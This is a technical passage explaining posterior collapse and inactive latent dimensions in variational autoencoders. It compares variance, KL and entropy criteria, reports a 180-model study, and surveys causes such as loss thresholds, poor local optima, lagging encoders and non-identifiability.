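- **Active:** σ² averages at most 0.1, and its variance is at most 0.1.
- **Mixed:** anything else.

Suppose a model has three dimensions, each with means that average zero. In dimension A, the means have a variance of 0.96, and σ² is 0.04 for every image. In dimension B, the means have a variance of 0.0001, and σ² is 1 for every image. Dimension C encodes the position of a ball, so it behaves like A for the 30% of images that show a ball and like B for the rest.

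| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the means above 0.01 | 0.96: active | 0.0001: inactive | 0.29: active |
| KL term below 0.01 nats for 99% of images | 0% of images: not inactive | 100%: inactive | 70%: not inactive |
| Average of σ², and its variance | 0.04 and 0: active | 1 and 0: inactive | 0.71 and 0.19: mixed |

The average KL terms are 1.61 nats for A, 0.00005 for B and 0.48 for C.

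The variance and KL rules do not distinguish A from C, but they are better than Bonheme and Grzes's working rule at recognising rarely used dimensions as active. If the ball appears in only 10% of images, σ² in dimension C averages 0.904 and has a variance of 0.083, so the working rule labels the dimension inactive. But the variance of its means is 0.096, almost ten times the usual cut-off, and its KL term is above 1 nat whenever there is a ball. In this example, the variance and KL rules label the dimension inactive only if about 1% of images or fewer show the ball.

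The rules also give different results for the constant dimension from the first section, for which the encoder gives μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 whatever the image. Its KL term is 2.25 nats and its σ² is 0.04, so the two rules that use those numbers count it as active. Only the variance rule correctly classes it as useless. Such dimensions should be rare after training, because they add to the loss without improving the picture.

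All three rules use only the encoder's output. The definition by Rolínek and colleagues also requires that the decoder ignore the inactive dimensions, and checking this means running the decoder.

### Entropy as a fourth criterion

Clapham and colleagues propose using the entropy of the mean code, which measures how unpredictable a dimension's mean is from image to image. To show how this relates to the older rules, they consider how well one could predict the means using different families of distributions. Predicting them with the standard normal prior gives an average loss of ½ ln 2π + ½E[μ²], which contains the part of the KL term that depends on the mean. Predicting them with the best-fitting bell curve gives ½ ln(2πe Var(μ)), which depends only on the variance. Allowing any distribution at all lowers the loss to the entropy, h(μ). More choice can never make the best prediction worse,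 so

½ ln 2π + ½E[μ²] ≥ ½ ln(2πe Var(μ)) ≥ h(μ)

A tiny variance therefore guarantees a low entropy. If the means in A and B follow bell curves, the entropies of A, C and B are about 1.40, −1.20 and −3.19 nats. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and only the order matters here.)

But low entropy does not guarantee a tiny variance. Suppose half the images contain a ball, and a dimension's means cluster around +1 for those images and around −1 for the rest, with a spread of 0.001 in each cluster. The dimension's variance is 1, but its entropy is −4.80 nats, lower than B's. An entropy rule alone could label this dimension inactive even though it encodes exactly whether there is a ball.

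### The test on 180 models

Clapham and colleagues compared the entropy and variance rules on four kinds of model. They trained each kind on MNIST, dSprites and smallNORB with five penalty strengths and three random seeds per combination, for a total of 180 models.

| Model | Latent dimensions | What training penalises besides reconstruction error | Models with a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 10 | The KL term | 22 of 45 |
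| Identifiable VAE | 30 | A KL term whose prior depends on a label | 39 of 45 |
| Least-volume autoencoder | 128 | The volume of the latent space, based on the product of the dimensions' variances | 35 of 45 |
| L2 autoencoder | 10 | The squared size of the code | 0 of 45 |

The two autoencoders at the bottom add no noise to the code and have no prior. The last one was a control, and the researchers did not expect it to develop inactive dimensions.

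To find a split, they sorted each model's dimensions by entropy and looked for the first large gap. The gap had to have at least three dimensions below it, and it had to be at least ten times the typical spacing between those dimensions and much wider than the estimator's random error could produce. They found such a gap in 96 models. The others had either a continuous range of entropies or total collapse. No β-VAE trained on MNIST had a split, because those models used all ten dimensions.

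In the 96 models, the entropy criterion and the 0.01 rule disagreed on 52 of about 5,900 dimensions, or just under 1%. They agree so closely because a wide gap separates inactive dimensions from active ones. In one identifiable VAE trained on smallNORB, 19 of the 30 dimensions had estimated entropies between 0.0016 and 0.0085 nats, while the next lowest had 0.24. (This estimator gives values near zero for a constant dimension, so these figures are not comparable with the entropies of A, B and C.) Any cut-off between 0.0085 and 0.24 would label the same 19 dimensions inactive. The variances have a similar gap, and 0.01 usually lies inside it.

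The comparison includes only models already found to have a wide gap, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive. About three-quarters of the dimensions also come from the least-volume autoencoders, which have 128 each. The procedure requires at least three inactive dimensions, so it cannot identify a ten-dimensional β-VAE with only one or two. The result is good evidence that the cut-off doesn't matter in models with an obvious split, but little evidence about borderline dimensions in other models.

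### When variance misleads

A few extreme values can account for most of a dimension's variance. Clapham and colleagues built artificial dimensions in which most values lay close to zero and a few were far away, while keeping the total variance constant. For example, a dimension has a variance of about 1 if 99% of its values have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other 1% have a standard deviation of about 10. A standard normal dimension has the same variance, so no variance cut-off can separate the two, although their entropies differ greatly. Such dimensions are unlikely to be common in VAEs, because a mean of 10 adds 50 nats to the KL term for that image.

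A more practical concern is that the variance of the means depends on the dimension's scale. Suppose the encoder divides dimension A's means and noise by 100, and the decoder multiplies the value by 100 before using it. The decoder receives the same information, but the variance of the means falls from 0.96 to 0.000096, so dimension A now counts as inactive under the 0.01 rule. Entropy also falls, so it can mislead in the same way.

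In a VAE, the KL term normally discourages such shrinking. Dividing A by 100 lowers σ² from 0.04 to 0.000004 and raises the average KL term from 1.61 to 5.71 nats. An autoencoder without noise needs some other constraint to fix the scale, so the least-volume model limits how steeply its decoder's output can change with the latent code. A VAE with a very small weight on the KL term, like Sheriff and Pai's, also does little to discourage shrinking. Comparing the variance of the means with σ² is safer in such a model, because shrinking a dimension leaves their ratio unchanged.

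### What makes a VAE identifiable

An ordinary VAE has no unique code, because a rotation like the one that mixed position and size in the previous section leaves the distribution of images unchanged. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved that the model can avoid most of this ambiguity if it receives an extra variable for each image, such as a class label. The encoder receives the label as well as the image, and each label has its own prior, in which the dimensions are independent.

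For example, suppose an object's position x has a variance of 1 in images of circles and 4 in images of squares, while its size s has a variance of 1 in both. The rotated dimensions u and v are still independent for circles, but for squares they have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so the rotated code breaks the assumption that the dimensions are independent for every label. With enough labels and a few further conditions, the data determine each dimension up to a simple transformation, such as a change of scale, but they don't determine the order of the dimensions. A model with this property is called an identifiable VAE, or iVAE.

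The label also changes what "inactive" means. *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE* (Kim, Liu and Wei, 2022) defines posterior collapse in these models as the encoder's output matching the prior for the image's label. A collapsed code can therefore depend on the label, but on nothing else in the image. If a dimension's prior has a mean of 0.01 for toy cars and −0.01 for toy planes, an encoder that matches this prior has a KL term of zero for that dimension, but the mean it outputs still reveals the category.

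The entropies were tentative evidence of such a trace. In the β-VAEs, the entropies of the inactive dimensions were indistinguishable from those of artificial dimensions without information. In the iVAEs, the typical entropy of the inactive dimensions was five to seven times the noise baseline, and at least three times the baseline in all 39 models with a split.

### What the inactive dimensions still held

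Clapham and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to predict each image's label from the mean code. The label was the toy's category in smallNORB, the shape in dSprites and the digit in MNIST. They compared the active dimensions alone with all the dimensions together, after rescaling each dimension to the same variance. As a control, they replaced the inactive dimensions with an equal number of random noise dimensions. The table shows the accuracy in per cent, pooled over the models with a split:

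| Model and dataset | Active only | Active and inactive | Active and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| iVAE, MNIST | 97.4 | 98.5 | 96.7 |
| iVAE, smallNORB | 63.8 | 96.7 | 61.2 |
| iVAE, dSprites | 43.1 | 80.1 | 42.0 |
| β-VAE, smallNORB | 54.1 | 60.5 | 53.4 |
| β-VAE, dSprites | 44.1 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Least-volume, MNIST | 78.4 | 86.7 | 74.4 |
| Least-volume, smallNORB | 68.4 | 79.0 | 65.0 |
| Least-volume, dSprites | 43.1 | 47.5 | 42.7 |

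Adding the inactive dimensions improved the classifier's accuracy in every case, by far the most for the iVAEs trained on smallNORB and dSprites. Adding noise dimensions usually lowered accuracy slightly, so the gain did not come merely from giving the classifier more inputs.

On smallNORB, the inactive dimensions of the iVAEs raised classification accuracy from 62.6% to 75.2% even without rescaling, so rescaling did not create the signal. A linear classifier can compensate for a dimension's tiny values by giving it a large weight, but classifiers are usually trained with a penalty on large weights. Weakening this penalty shrank the difference between the raw and rescaled results from 20.7 points to 0.4.

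The large iVAE gains have no direct use for recognising toys, because the encoder needs the toy's category to compute the code. The classifier may also simply be recovering the label that the encoder received. Clapham and colleagues therefore tried to predict other properties that do not depend on the label, so a copy of the label could not explain any gains. On dSprites, the inactive dimensions raised accuracy from 41.0% to 51.2% for size and from 17.1% to 23.0% for position. On smallNORB, they raised it from 14.7% to 18.5% for the direction the toy faced and from 16.1% to 19.4% for the camera's height. Noise did not improve any of these scores.

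Another possibility is that the inactive dimensions only repeat what the active ones hold. To check this, the researchers regressed the active means out of the inactive ones and trained the classifiers again. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 96.35% to 96.22% on smallNORB and from 80.13% to 80.28% on dSprites. But if this regression was linear, as is usual, it could have missed nonlinear copies. Suppose an active dimension holds x and an inactive one holds a faint copy of x². A linear classifier can use x² to separate values of x near zero from values far away on either side, but it can't do this with x alone. When x is symmetric around zero, a linear regression on x removes nothing from x². Some of the gains may therefore come from information that the active dimensions already hold, in a form the classifier can use more easily. This seems especially plausible for position, which VAEs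 usually encode well but which the classifier could predict only 17.1% of the time from the active dimensions.

#### The single 128-dimensional β-VAE

The β-VAEs in the main experiment had only ten dimensions, so few were inactive. Clapham and colleagues trained another with 128 dimensions on dSprites, of which 118 were inactive. Adding these to the active dimensions improved predictions by 7 points for size, 8 for orientation and 18 to 22 for position. The inactive dimensions alone, without rescaling, predicted the shape correctly 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. This model was trained without labels, so inactive dimensions can retain information even when the model is not identifiable.

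A likely source of the information in an inactive dimension is the encoder's last layer, which typically computes each mean as a weighted sum of image features. Training shrinks the weights for an inactive dimension, but if they do not reach exactly zero, the mean still depends slightly on those features.

Taken one at a time, 94% of the iVAEs' inactive dimensions predicted the shape better than chance, compared with 34% in the large β-VAE. The best single dimension reached 56.3% accuracy in the iVAEs and 39.3% in the β-VAE. The comparison uses only one trained β-VAE, and another seed or value of β might give different figures. The researchers describe the models as matched in capacity, although the β-VAE had 128 dimensions and the iVAEs had 30.

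#### How much credit the inactive group deserves

The researchers also used the Shapley value to divide credit for the classifier's accuracy between the active and inactive groups. It averages the accuracy a group adds on its own and the accuracy it adds to the other group. In the smallNORB iVAEs, the inactive dimensions alone reached 87.5% accuracy after rescaling, 67.5 points above the 20% expected from guessing among five categories. Adding them to the active dimensions raised accuracy by 32.9 points. The average of these two gains is 50.2 points, about 65% of the 76.7 points that both groups together gain over guessing.

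Across all datasets, the inactive group's share of the credit was 67% in iVAEs, 49% in least-volume autoencoders and 42% in β-VAEs. Much of that share is due to the number of inactive dimensions. When Clapham and colleagues divided the dimensions at random into groups of the same sizes, the random group as large as the inactive one received about as much credit as the inactive group in iVAEs and almost 4 percentage points more in the other two kinds of model. After rescaling, an inactive dimension in an iVAE was therefore about as useful for predicting the label as an average dimension in the same code.

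### Readable by a classifier, useless to a decoder

All these results come from the mean code. With the sampled code, accuracy from the inactive dimensions fell from 87.5% to 20.1% in the smallNORB iVAEs, slightly below the 21.2% from always choosing the most common category. In the β-VAEs, it fell from 37.3% to 19.7%. Accuracy from the active dimensions fell much less, from 62.3% to 56.1% in the iVAEs. Bonheme and Grzes had already found the same pattern in β-VAEs trained on dSprites, where the inactive dimensions helped a classifier in the mean code but were no better than guessing in the sampled code.

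Suppose an inactive dimension has a mean of 0.005 for every car and −0.005 for every plane. In the mean code, the sign always reveals the category. The sampled code adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the sign is right in only 50.2% of draws. Rescaling no longer helps, because it enlarges the noise as much as the signal. Averaging many draws would help, but the decoder receives only one, and reducing the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 would take 10,000.

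Clapham and colleagues give a general limit on the information that gets through, assuming that the noise level is the same for every image:

information ≤ ½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²)

The limit is ½ ln 25, or 1.61 nats, for dimension A and 0.00005 nats for dimension B. Twenty dimensions like B could together transmit at most 0.001 nats, while identifying one of five equally likely categories takes ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Because these dimensions can carry so little information, the decoder should learn to ignore them, for the reason given in the first section.

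The study did not test whether the inactive dimensions affected the decoders' output. After training, a researcher can give the decoder the mean code without noise, so the faint signal could in principle affect the picture. A researcher could test this by swapping the inactive means between a car and a plane while keeping the active dimensions fixed. Differences of about 0.01 might have no visible effect even if the decoder is responsive to these dimensions, so the researcher should also multiply the differences by 100, which brings them to the scale of the noise the decoder received in training. The removal test by Burda and colleagues suggests that the picture would stay the same in an ordinary VAE, but it did not include iVAEs.

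The table below gives an example of each combination of encoder information and decoder response. "Information" here means anything a classifier can detect in the mean code, however faint.

| | The decoder responds | The decoder does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| **The encoder supplies information** | The two dimensions that together encoded floor colour in Leeb and colleagues' β-VAE | Probably the inactive dimensions in the smallNORB iVAEs: a classifier could read the toy's category from them, but nobody tested the decoder |
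| **The encoder supplies little or none** | The single dimension in He and colleagues' sequence model partway through training, when only the decoder had begun to use it | The same dimension at the end of training, after posterior collapse |

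## Why do dimensions become inactive?

A dimension can become inactive because using it would increase the KL term more than it would reduce reconstruction error, or because training never reached a solution in which using it lowers the total loss. The first cause follows an exact rule in a VAE that computes only weighted sums, and much of that rule also applies to deeper networks. Other experiments show dimensions becoming inactive for reasons the rule does not cover.

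### The rule in a linear model

Lucas and colleagues analysed a linear VAE, whose encoder and decoder contain no nonlinear functions. They proved that its best solution matches principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the patterns of pixel change along which images vary most. One such pattern, or direction, might make the top of the picture lighter and the bottom darker. Every image has a score x on each direction. Scores on different directions are uncorrelated, so we can separately work out the benefit and penalty of encoding each direction.

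Take one direction whose scores have a mean of zero and a variance of λ. The encoder outputs μ = vx, with the same noise σ for every image, and the decoder rebuilds the score as wz. The decoder also has a noise variance, written σₓ² here to keep it apart from the encoder's σ². A larger σₓ² makes the loss more tolerant of errors, because the reconstruction error is the squared error divided by 2σₓ², plus a constant. The best solution then follows in four steps:

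1. Set the scale of z. Doubling every z and halving w gives the same picture, so only the KL term depends on the scale. For a given ratio of signal to noise, its average is lowest when Var(μ) + σ² = 1, and it then equals −½ ln σ².
2. Choose the decoder's weight. When z has a variance of 1, the best w is the covariance of x and z, which is vλ. The remaining squared error is λ − w². Since Var(μ) = v²λ = 1 − σ², this comes to λσ².
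3. Add the two parts: loss = λσ²/(2σₓ²) − (β/2) ln σ² + constant.
4. Find the minimum. The slope with respect to σ² is λ/(2σₓ²) − β/(2σ²), which is zero at σ² = βσₓ²/λ.

Because the two variances add to 1, σ² cannot exceed 1. If λ is greater than βσₓ², the minimum lies below 1 and the dimension is active, with an average KL term of ½ ln(λ/βσₓ²). Otherwise the loss keeps falling until σ² reaches 1, and the dimension stays at the prior. A direction is therefore worth encoding only if

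λ > βσₓ²

Suppose the data vary along four directions, with variances of 4, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and σₓ² = 1:

| Data variance λ | Mean-code variance, β = 1 | KL term in nats, β = 1 | Decoder weight, β = 1 | Mean-code variance, β = 2 | KL term in nats, β = 2 | Decoder weight, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
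| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two dimensions are active at β = 1 and only one at β = 2. A model with ten latent dimensions would therefore leave eight inactive at β = 1. It would leave at least six inactive at any β because the data have only four directions. This example meets the two conditions that Clapham and colleagues find in most accounts of partial collapse: more dimensions than necessary to represent the data, and pressure to use few of them. Their least-volume autoencoders developed inactive dimensions without a KL term, so the pressure can have another source.

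In a fully trained linear model, the encoder's signal and the decoder's weight reach zero together, so a dimension that the encoder leaves at the prior also has no effect on the decoder's output. For a direction with variance λ, the decoder's weight is w = √(λ − βσₓ²) and the mean-code variance is w²/λ. When β = 1 and σₓ² = 1, a direction with a variance of 1.01 is just above the threshold. Its weight is 0.10 and its mean-code variance is 0.0099, slightly below the usual cut-off for an active dimension.

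The squared error left in each active direction is βσₓ², regardless of the direction's original variance. This error is mostly encoder noise, which cannot be predicted from a second dimension, so encoding the same direction twice does not lower the total loss.

Lucas and colleagues show that, for the case β = 1, dimensions also become inactive when the linear model is fitted by exact maximum likelihood, with no encoder and no KL term, so the KL term can't be the full explanation. The model predicts a variance of w² + σₓ² along each direction, where w is the weight. If the real variance is 0.6 and σₓ² is 1, the model already predicts too much variance at w = 0, and any other weight makes the fit worse. They also proved that the VAE's loss has no local optima beyond those of exact maximum likelihood.

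### When the decoder learns its noise level

Many programs fix σₓ² at 1. If the model learns σₓ², the threshold moves during training. The best value of σₓ² is the average squared error, so in the example it starts at (4 + 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/4, about 1.58, when every dimension is inactive. Only the first direction's variance exceeds that. Once a dimension encodes this direction, σₓ² falls to the average of the other three variances, 0.77, and the second direction becomes worth encoding. Encoding the second direction lowers σₓ² to 0.4, which makes the third worth encoding if the model has a third latent dimension.

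When a linear model learns σₓ², the threshold at β = 1 is the average of the leftover variances. Unless those variances are all equal, at least one is above the average, so the model can't get stuck with a spare dimension while there is still a useful direction to encode.

Lucas and colleagues tested how far this holds in nonlinear VAEs, with 200 latent dimensions for MNIST and 500 for CelebA. The table shows the percentage of inactive dimensions, averaged over five runs:

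| σₓ² (fixed, or at the start) | MNIST, fixed | MNIST, learned | CelebA, fixed | CelebA, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 74 | 81 | 53 |
| 1 | 27 | 48 | 3 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 29 | 33 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed σₓ², the MNIST results match the rule's prediction. The CelebA results mostly do too, but the increase from 3% to 33% as σₓ² falls from 1 to 0.1 is the opposite of what the rule predicts, and the paper does not explain it. The results with a learned σₓ², discussed below, are a bigger problem for the rule.

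### How the program adds up the error

Even if nobody chooses a value for σₓ², the way a program adds up the error sets one. A Gaussian decoder multiplies the summed squared error by 1/(2σₓ²). If the program adds the summed squared error directly to the KL term, that factor is 1, so σₓ² is ½. If it averages the squared error over a picture of 4,096 pixels, the factor is 1/4,096 and σₓ² is 2,048.

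No linear VAE could use its code at β = 1 with that second loss. When brightness runs from 0 to 1, each pixel's variance is at most 0.25, so the total variance across 4,096 pixels is at most 1,024, below the threshold. A nonlinear network would do little better, because always outputting the average image gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. Even perfect reconstruction therefore could not offset an average KL term above 0.25 nats, or about a third of a bit.

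In Sheriff and Pai's table tennis model, the threshold βσₓ² may have been much like an ordinary VAE's, even though they weighted the reconstruction error several orders of magnitude above the KL term. If they averaged the error over 4,096 pixels and used a ratio of 1,000, the threshold would be 2,048/1,000, or about 2.

The white ball from the earlier example covers 3 by 3 pixels and is equally likely to be anywhere on a black picture. Leaving it out gives a summed squared error of 9. At a ratio of 1,000, drawing it correctly would lower the reconstruction loss by 9 × 1,000/4,096, or 2.2 nats, but specifying one of 4,096 positions would add ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats. Drawing the ball therefore doesn't reduce the total loss until the ratio is nearly 3,800. Specifying a rough position is even less efficient, because locating the ball to within a 5-by-5 patch takes 5.1 nats and removes only about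 a quarter of the error. A model could therefore omit the ball and leave several dimensions inactive simply because its loss puts so little weight on nine pixels.

### Two classes and a phase transition

The same threshold appears in a model that looks quite different. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* considers data that contain only two pictures, a and −a, equally often. A single number R determines the best code:

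R = a²/(2βσₓ²)

The encoder gives the two pictures different means when R is above ½ and gives both the prior when R is below ½. Data that take the values a and −a equally often have variance a², so R > ½ is equivalent to λ > βσₓ². The same condition applies to gradual variation within a class, such as the slant of a digit, so a VAE can lose the slant while still telling the digits apart.

As R rises past the threshold of ½, the two means move away from zero continuously. Just above the threshold, the squared distance of each mean from zero is about 2(R − ½), or roughly 0.02 at R = 0.51. Learning is also slow in this range. In a simplified model of training, a small separation between the means grows at a rate of 2(R − ½), which is 0.02 at R = 0.51 and 1 at R = 1. A dimension at R = 0.51 would therefore take about fifty times as long to emerge as one at R = 1, and someone who stopped training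 early would probably count it as inactive.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the rule to encoders and decoders of any form in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They start from total collapse, where the decoder outputs the average image and every dimension stays at the prior, and ask whether any small change to the two networks would lower the loss. No small change would lower it if βσₓ² exceeds the largest variance along any direction in the data. They call this a phase transition because the KL term drops to zero and stays there as σₓ² or β passes the threshold, much as a magnet loses its magnetisation above a certain temperature.

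The prediction agreed with results on three datasets. For artificial data whose largest variance was 1, the KL term reached zero at about σₓ² = 1. Small greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs had a largest variance of 23.78, and collapse again occurred at about that value of σₓ². The test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, used convolutional networks, fixed σₓ² at 1 and raised β instead. The results agreed with the predicted threshold of 22.15.

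This is good evidence about total collapse, but weaker evidence about single dimensions. Li and colleagues leave a theory of dimension-by-dimension collapse to future work, although their plots suggest that different dimensions reach the prior at different noise levels, as the linear rule predicts.

The proof also covers only small changes, and it assumes that the data follow a bell curve in every direction. Real images can have a much better solution that no series of small improvements reaches. This happens in the two-class model when one class is rare. If 1% of the images belong to the rare class, giving it its own place in the code lowers the loss once the squared difference between the two pictures exceeds about 15βσₓ². But if the model starts out treating the two classes alike, no small change lowers the loss until the squared difference exceeds about 101βσₓ². Between those values,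 whether the model ever separates the classes can depend on its starting point.

The ball on the black picture has the same problem. Its total variance of 9 is spread over thousands of directions, none with a variance above 0.02 (treating opposite edges of the picture as joined). At a ratio of 5,000, the threshold βσₓ² is 0.41. Drawing the ball exactly would remove 11 nats from the loss and add a little over 8.3, so the total would fall. But because the variance in every direction is far below the threshold, a model that starts without the ball can't reduce its loss by taking a small step towards drawing it.

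### Poor local optima

A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The learned-σₓ² results of Lucas and colleagues are direct evidence that training can end in local optima. All the MNIST runs ended with nearly the same decoder noise, between 1.18 and 1.32, so the linear rule would predict nearly the same number of inactive dimensions in each. But the proportion of inactive dimensions ranged from 23% to 74%, depending on the initial value of σₓ². The final training objective also varied, from −1,011 to −1,039 nats, so the runs did not encode the images equally well.

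Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, proved that even a slight departure from linearity can create such a trap. Their example has two images of two pixels each, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and one latent dimension. A linear VAE would start using this dimension, because the variance along the direction that changes both pixels together is 2, while the learned noise variance in the collapsed state is only 1. They then passed the decoder's output through a function that sets values within α of zero to zero and moves all other values towards zero by α. With this function, the collapsed state can be a local optimum for any α above zero. This is probably because, when the decoder's weight w is tiny, w times the latent code z almost never reaches α in size. Increasing w slightly then doesn't change the image, while putting information into the code still adds to the KL term.

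Deep networks have a more ordinary version of this problem. Dai and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, both as VAEs and as plain autoencoders without noise or a KL term. As they added layers, the plain autoencoder's training error first fell and then rose. A deeper network can reproduce anything a shallower one does, so the rise must come from training getting stuck. Convolutional and residual networks showed the same pattern on other images.

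Poor reconstruction can make latent dimensions inactive by raising σₓ². A network that rebuilds images badly has a large average error, so the best σₓ² is large, which raises the threshold βσₓ². In VAEs trained on CelebA, more of the encoder's σ values lay near 1 as Dai and colleagues increased the number of convolutional layers at each scale from 2 to 5. This supports their account, although the histograms can't show whether depth made the dimensions inactive by raising σₓ² or in some other way.

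### An encoder that lags behind

He and colleagues put the blame on timing. In their sequence model, described in the first section, the decoder began to use the code before the encoder had put anything there. To explain why this leads to collapse, they rewrite the VAE's objective at β = 1 as

ln p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The first term is higher when the decoder makes the data more probable. The second penalises any difference between the encoder's output, q(z|x), and p(z|x), the distribution over codes that the decoder implies for that image. If the encoder still outputs the prior for every image, the decoder can remove this difference by ignoring the code, and training then no longer pushes either one to change.

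If this explanation is right, training the encoder harder at the start should help. Junxian He and colleagues tested this without changing the loss. Before each decoder update, they updated the encoder until it nearly stopped improving, typically 30 to 100 times, and they returned to normal training after a few epochs. The average number of active dimensions, out of 32, rose from 0 to 8 on text from Yahoo, from 0 to 7.4 on Yelp reviews, and from 3 to 5.6 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. The models also assigned slightly higher probability to held-out data in all three cases, so ordinary training had missed a better solution under the same loss.

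The effect on images was small, though, since more than 26 of the 32 dimensions stayed inactive on Omniglot. Lag also can't fully explain why dimensions become inactive, because the linear model leaves dimensions inactive even when the encoder is exactly right.

### Decoders that can do without the code

Those Omniglot models used a PixelCNN, a decoder that draws one pixel at a time based on the code and all the earlier pixels. Once it has drawn half a character, it can often predict the next pixel without the code. He et al. trained the same kind of network with no code, and its average loss on held-out images was 89.73 nats. The ordinary VAE reached 89.41, and the one with extra encoder updates reached 89.05, so the code reduced the loss by less than 1 nat per image. On the Yahoo text, a model without a code had a slightly lower loss (328.0) than the ordinary VAE (329.0).

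*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) describes how such a decoder could lose its last active dimensions. The KL term pushes σ towards 1 with a force of 1/σ − σ, which is about 2(1 − σ) when σ is near 1. The reconstruction error pushes the other way. In the linear model both forces shrink at the same rate, and their ratio approaches λ/(βσₓ²), which gives the threshold again. But if the reconstruction force shrinks like (1 − σ)², it is always weaker than the KL force close to σ = 1. A dimension that drifts into that region can't get out, however useful it might have been. Demisse assumes this faster shrinking and argues that it occurs in pixel-by-pixel decoders, so the explanation applies only where that assumption holds.

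Image quality doesn't reliably show whether a strong decoder uses its code. Demisse compared two PixelCNN models with almost the same likelihood (3.518 and 3.494 bits per pixel value) and estimated that one used 6.2 times as much of its decoder's capacity for the code as the other.

This cause probably doesn't apply to Sheriff and Pai's model. Their decoder receives only the code, so it cannot predict the paddle from pixels it has already generated.

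### Non-identifiability

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) argue in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* that collapse arises from the model and the data, and can occur without neural networks or approximate training. They call a latent code non-identifiable if, with the decoder's weights fixed, every value of the code makes the data equally probable. This differs from the identifiability of the iVAEs in the previous section, which concerns whether the data determine a unique code. They prove that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the code is non-identifiable.

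The first section showed that when the decoder ignores the code, the posterior equals the prior by Bayes' rule. The converse follows from the same rule. Since p(z|x) is proportional to p(z) × p(x|z), it can equal p(z) only if p(x|z) is the same for every z.

The theorem shows that an image carries no information about its code exactly when the decoder ignores the code, but it does not explain why training would produce such a decoder. The paper's example is more informative. The data form two well-separated clusters, and the model has a two-valued label, followed by a second latent variable and a very flexible decoder. In one best fit, each label value corresponds to one cluster. In another, both label values produce the whole dataset, and the decoder separates the clusters using the second variable. The label is useless in the second fit, but both fits make the data equally probable. Maximum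 likelihood therefore does not favor either, so a variable can go unused even without a poor optimum or an excessive penalty.

Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, also sees collapse as a property of the model. He connects it to an old problem in psychology, where a finite set of test scores never determines a person's underlying abilities exactly. But this kind of uncertainty is much milder than collapse. In the linear example, the direction with a variance of 1.5 has σ² = 0.67, so its code is very uncertain but still informative. Peeters also shows that the uncertainty disappears as the number of measurements grows. For images, this suggests that a factor affecting many pixels is much less likely to collapse than one affecting a few. This fits the linear rule, because λ sums the variance over all the pixels that change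 together.

### Telling the causes apart

Lowering β can reactivate dimensions that became inactive for almost any of these reasons, so reactivation alone does not identify the cause. The tests below are more specific. Several causes may operate in the same model.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction varies too little for the loss | Retrain from scratch at several values of β | Dimensions switch off at about the same β for every seed, and those encoding the smallest variances go first |
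| A poor local optimum | Train with a low β, then restore the original β and continue | Dimensions stay active, and the loss ends lower than in the original run |
| A network too deep to train well | Train the same network as a plain autoencoder | Its training error is higher than a shallower network's |
| A lagging encoder | Give the encoder extra updates from the start, with the same loss | More active dimensions and a lower loss |
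| A decoder that can do without the code | Train the decoder with no code | Held-out images are almost as probable as before |
| A tie between solutions | Compare runs from many seeds | Equal losses, but some runs use the dimension and others don't |

The extra encoder updates have to come early in training, before the decoder starts to ignore a dimension. After that, the dimension's true posterior no longer depends on the image, so training the encoder alone on a finished model would leave the dimension inactive whatever the original cause.

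The second test has a partial precedent. Lucas and colleagues report that when they trained with a reduced KL weight and then restored it, the dimensions typically collapsed again. The collapse in those models was probably due more to the loss than to an unlucky start.

### Why would a whole partition go quiet?

These causes all act on single dimensions or on the whole code, but Sheriff and Pai's quiet partition had four dimensions. They don't report whether those four were inactive, or how many of the model's 20 dimensions were, so what follows is inference.

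The loss does not depend on how the code is partitioned, so the simplest assumption is that inactive dimensions fall at random. If 12 of the 20 were inactive, the chance that a given partition of four contained only inactive ones would be

(12/20) × (11/19) × (10/18) × (9/17) ≈ 0.10

That understates how easily chance could produce the result, because a quiet partition of five would have attracted the same attention. The paper shows three partitions, of 5, 5 and 4 dimensions. The last column below gives the chance that at least one of them would be wholly inactive:

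| Inactive dimensions out of 20 | A given partition of four | At least one of the three shown |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 2% |
| 12 | 10% | 20% |
| 16 | 38% | 76% |

If the model mostly learned to recognise the game and draw its usual screen, 12 or even 16 inactive dimensions would not be surprising, and an inactive partition would need no special explanation. If only about 8 dimensions were inactive, chance would be a poor explanation for an inactive partition, and a cause that affects the whole partition would be more likely. For example, another partition might already hold everything the decoder needs, as in the shortcut problem, or the partition's own small network might not work properly.

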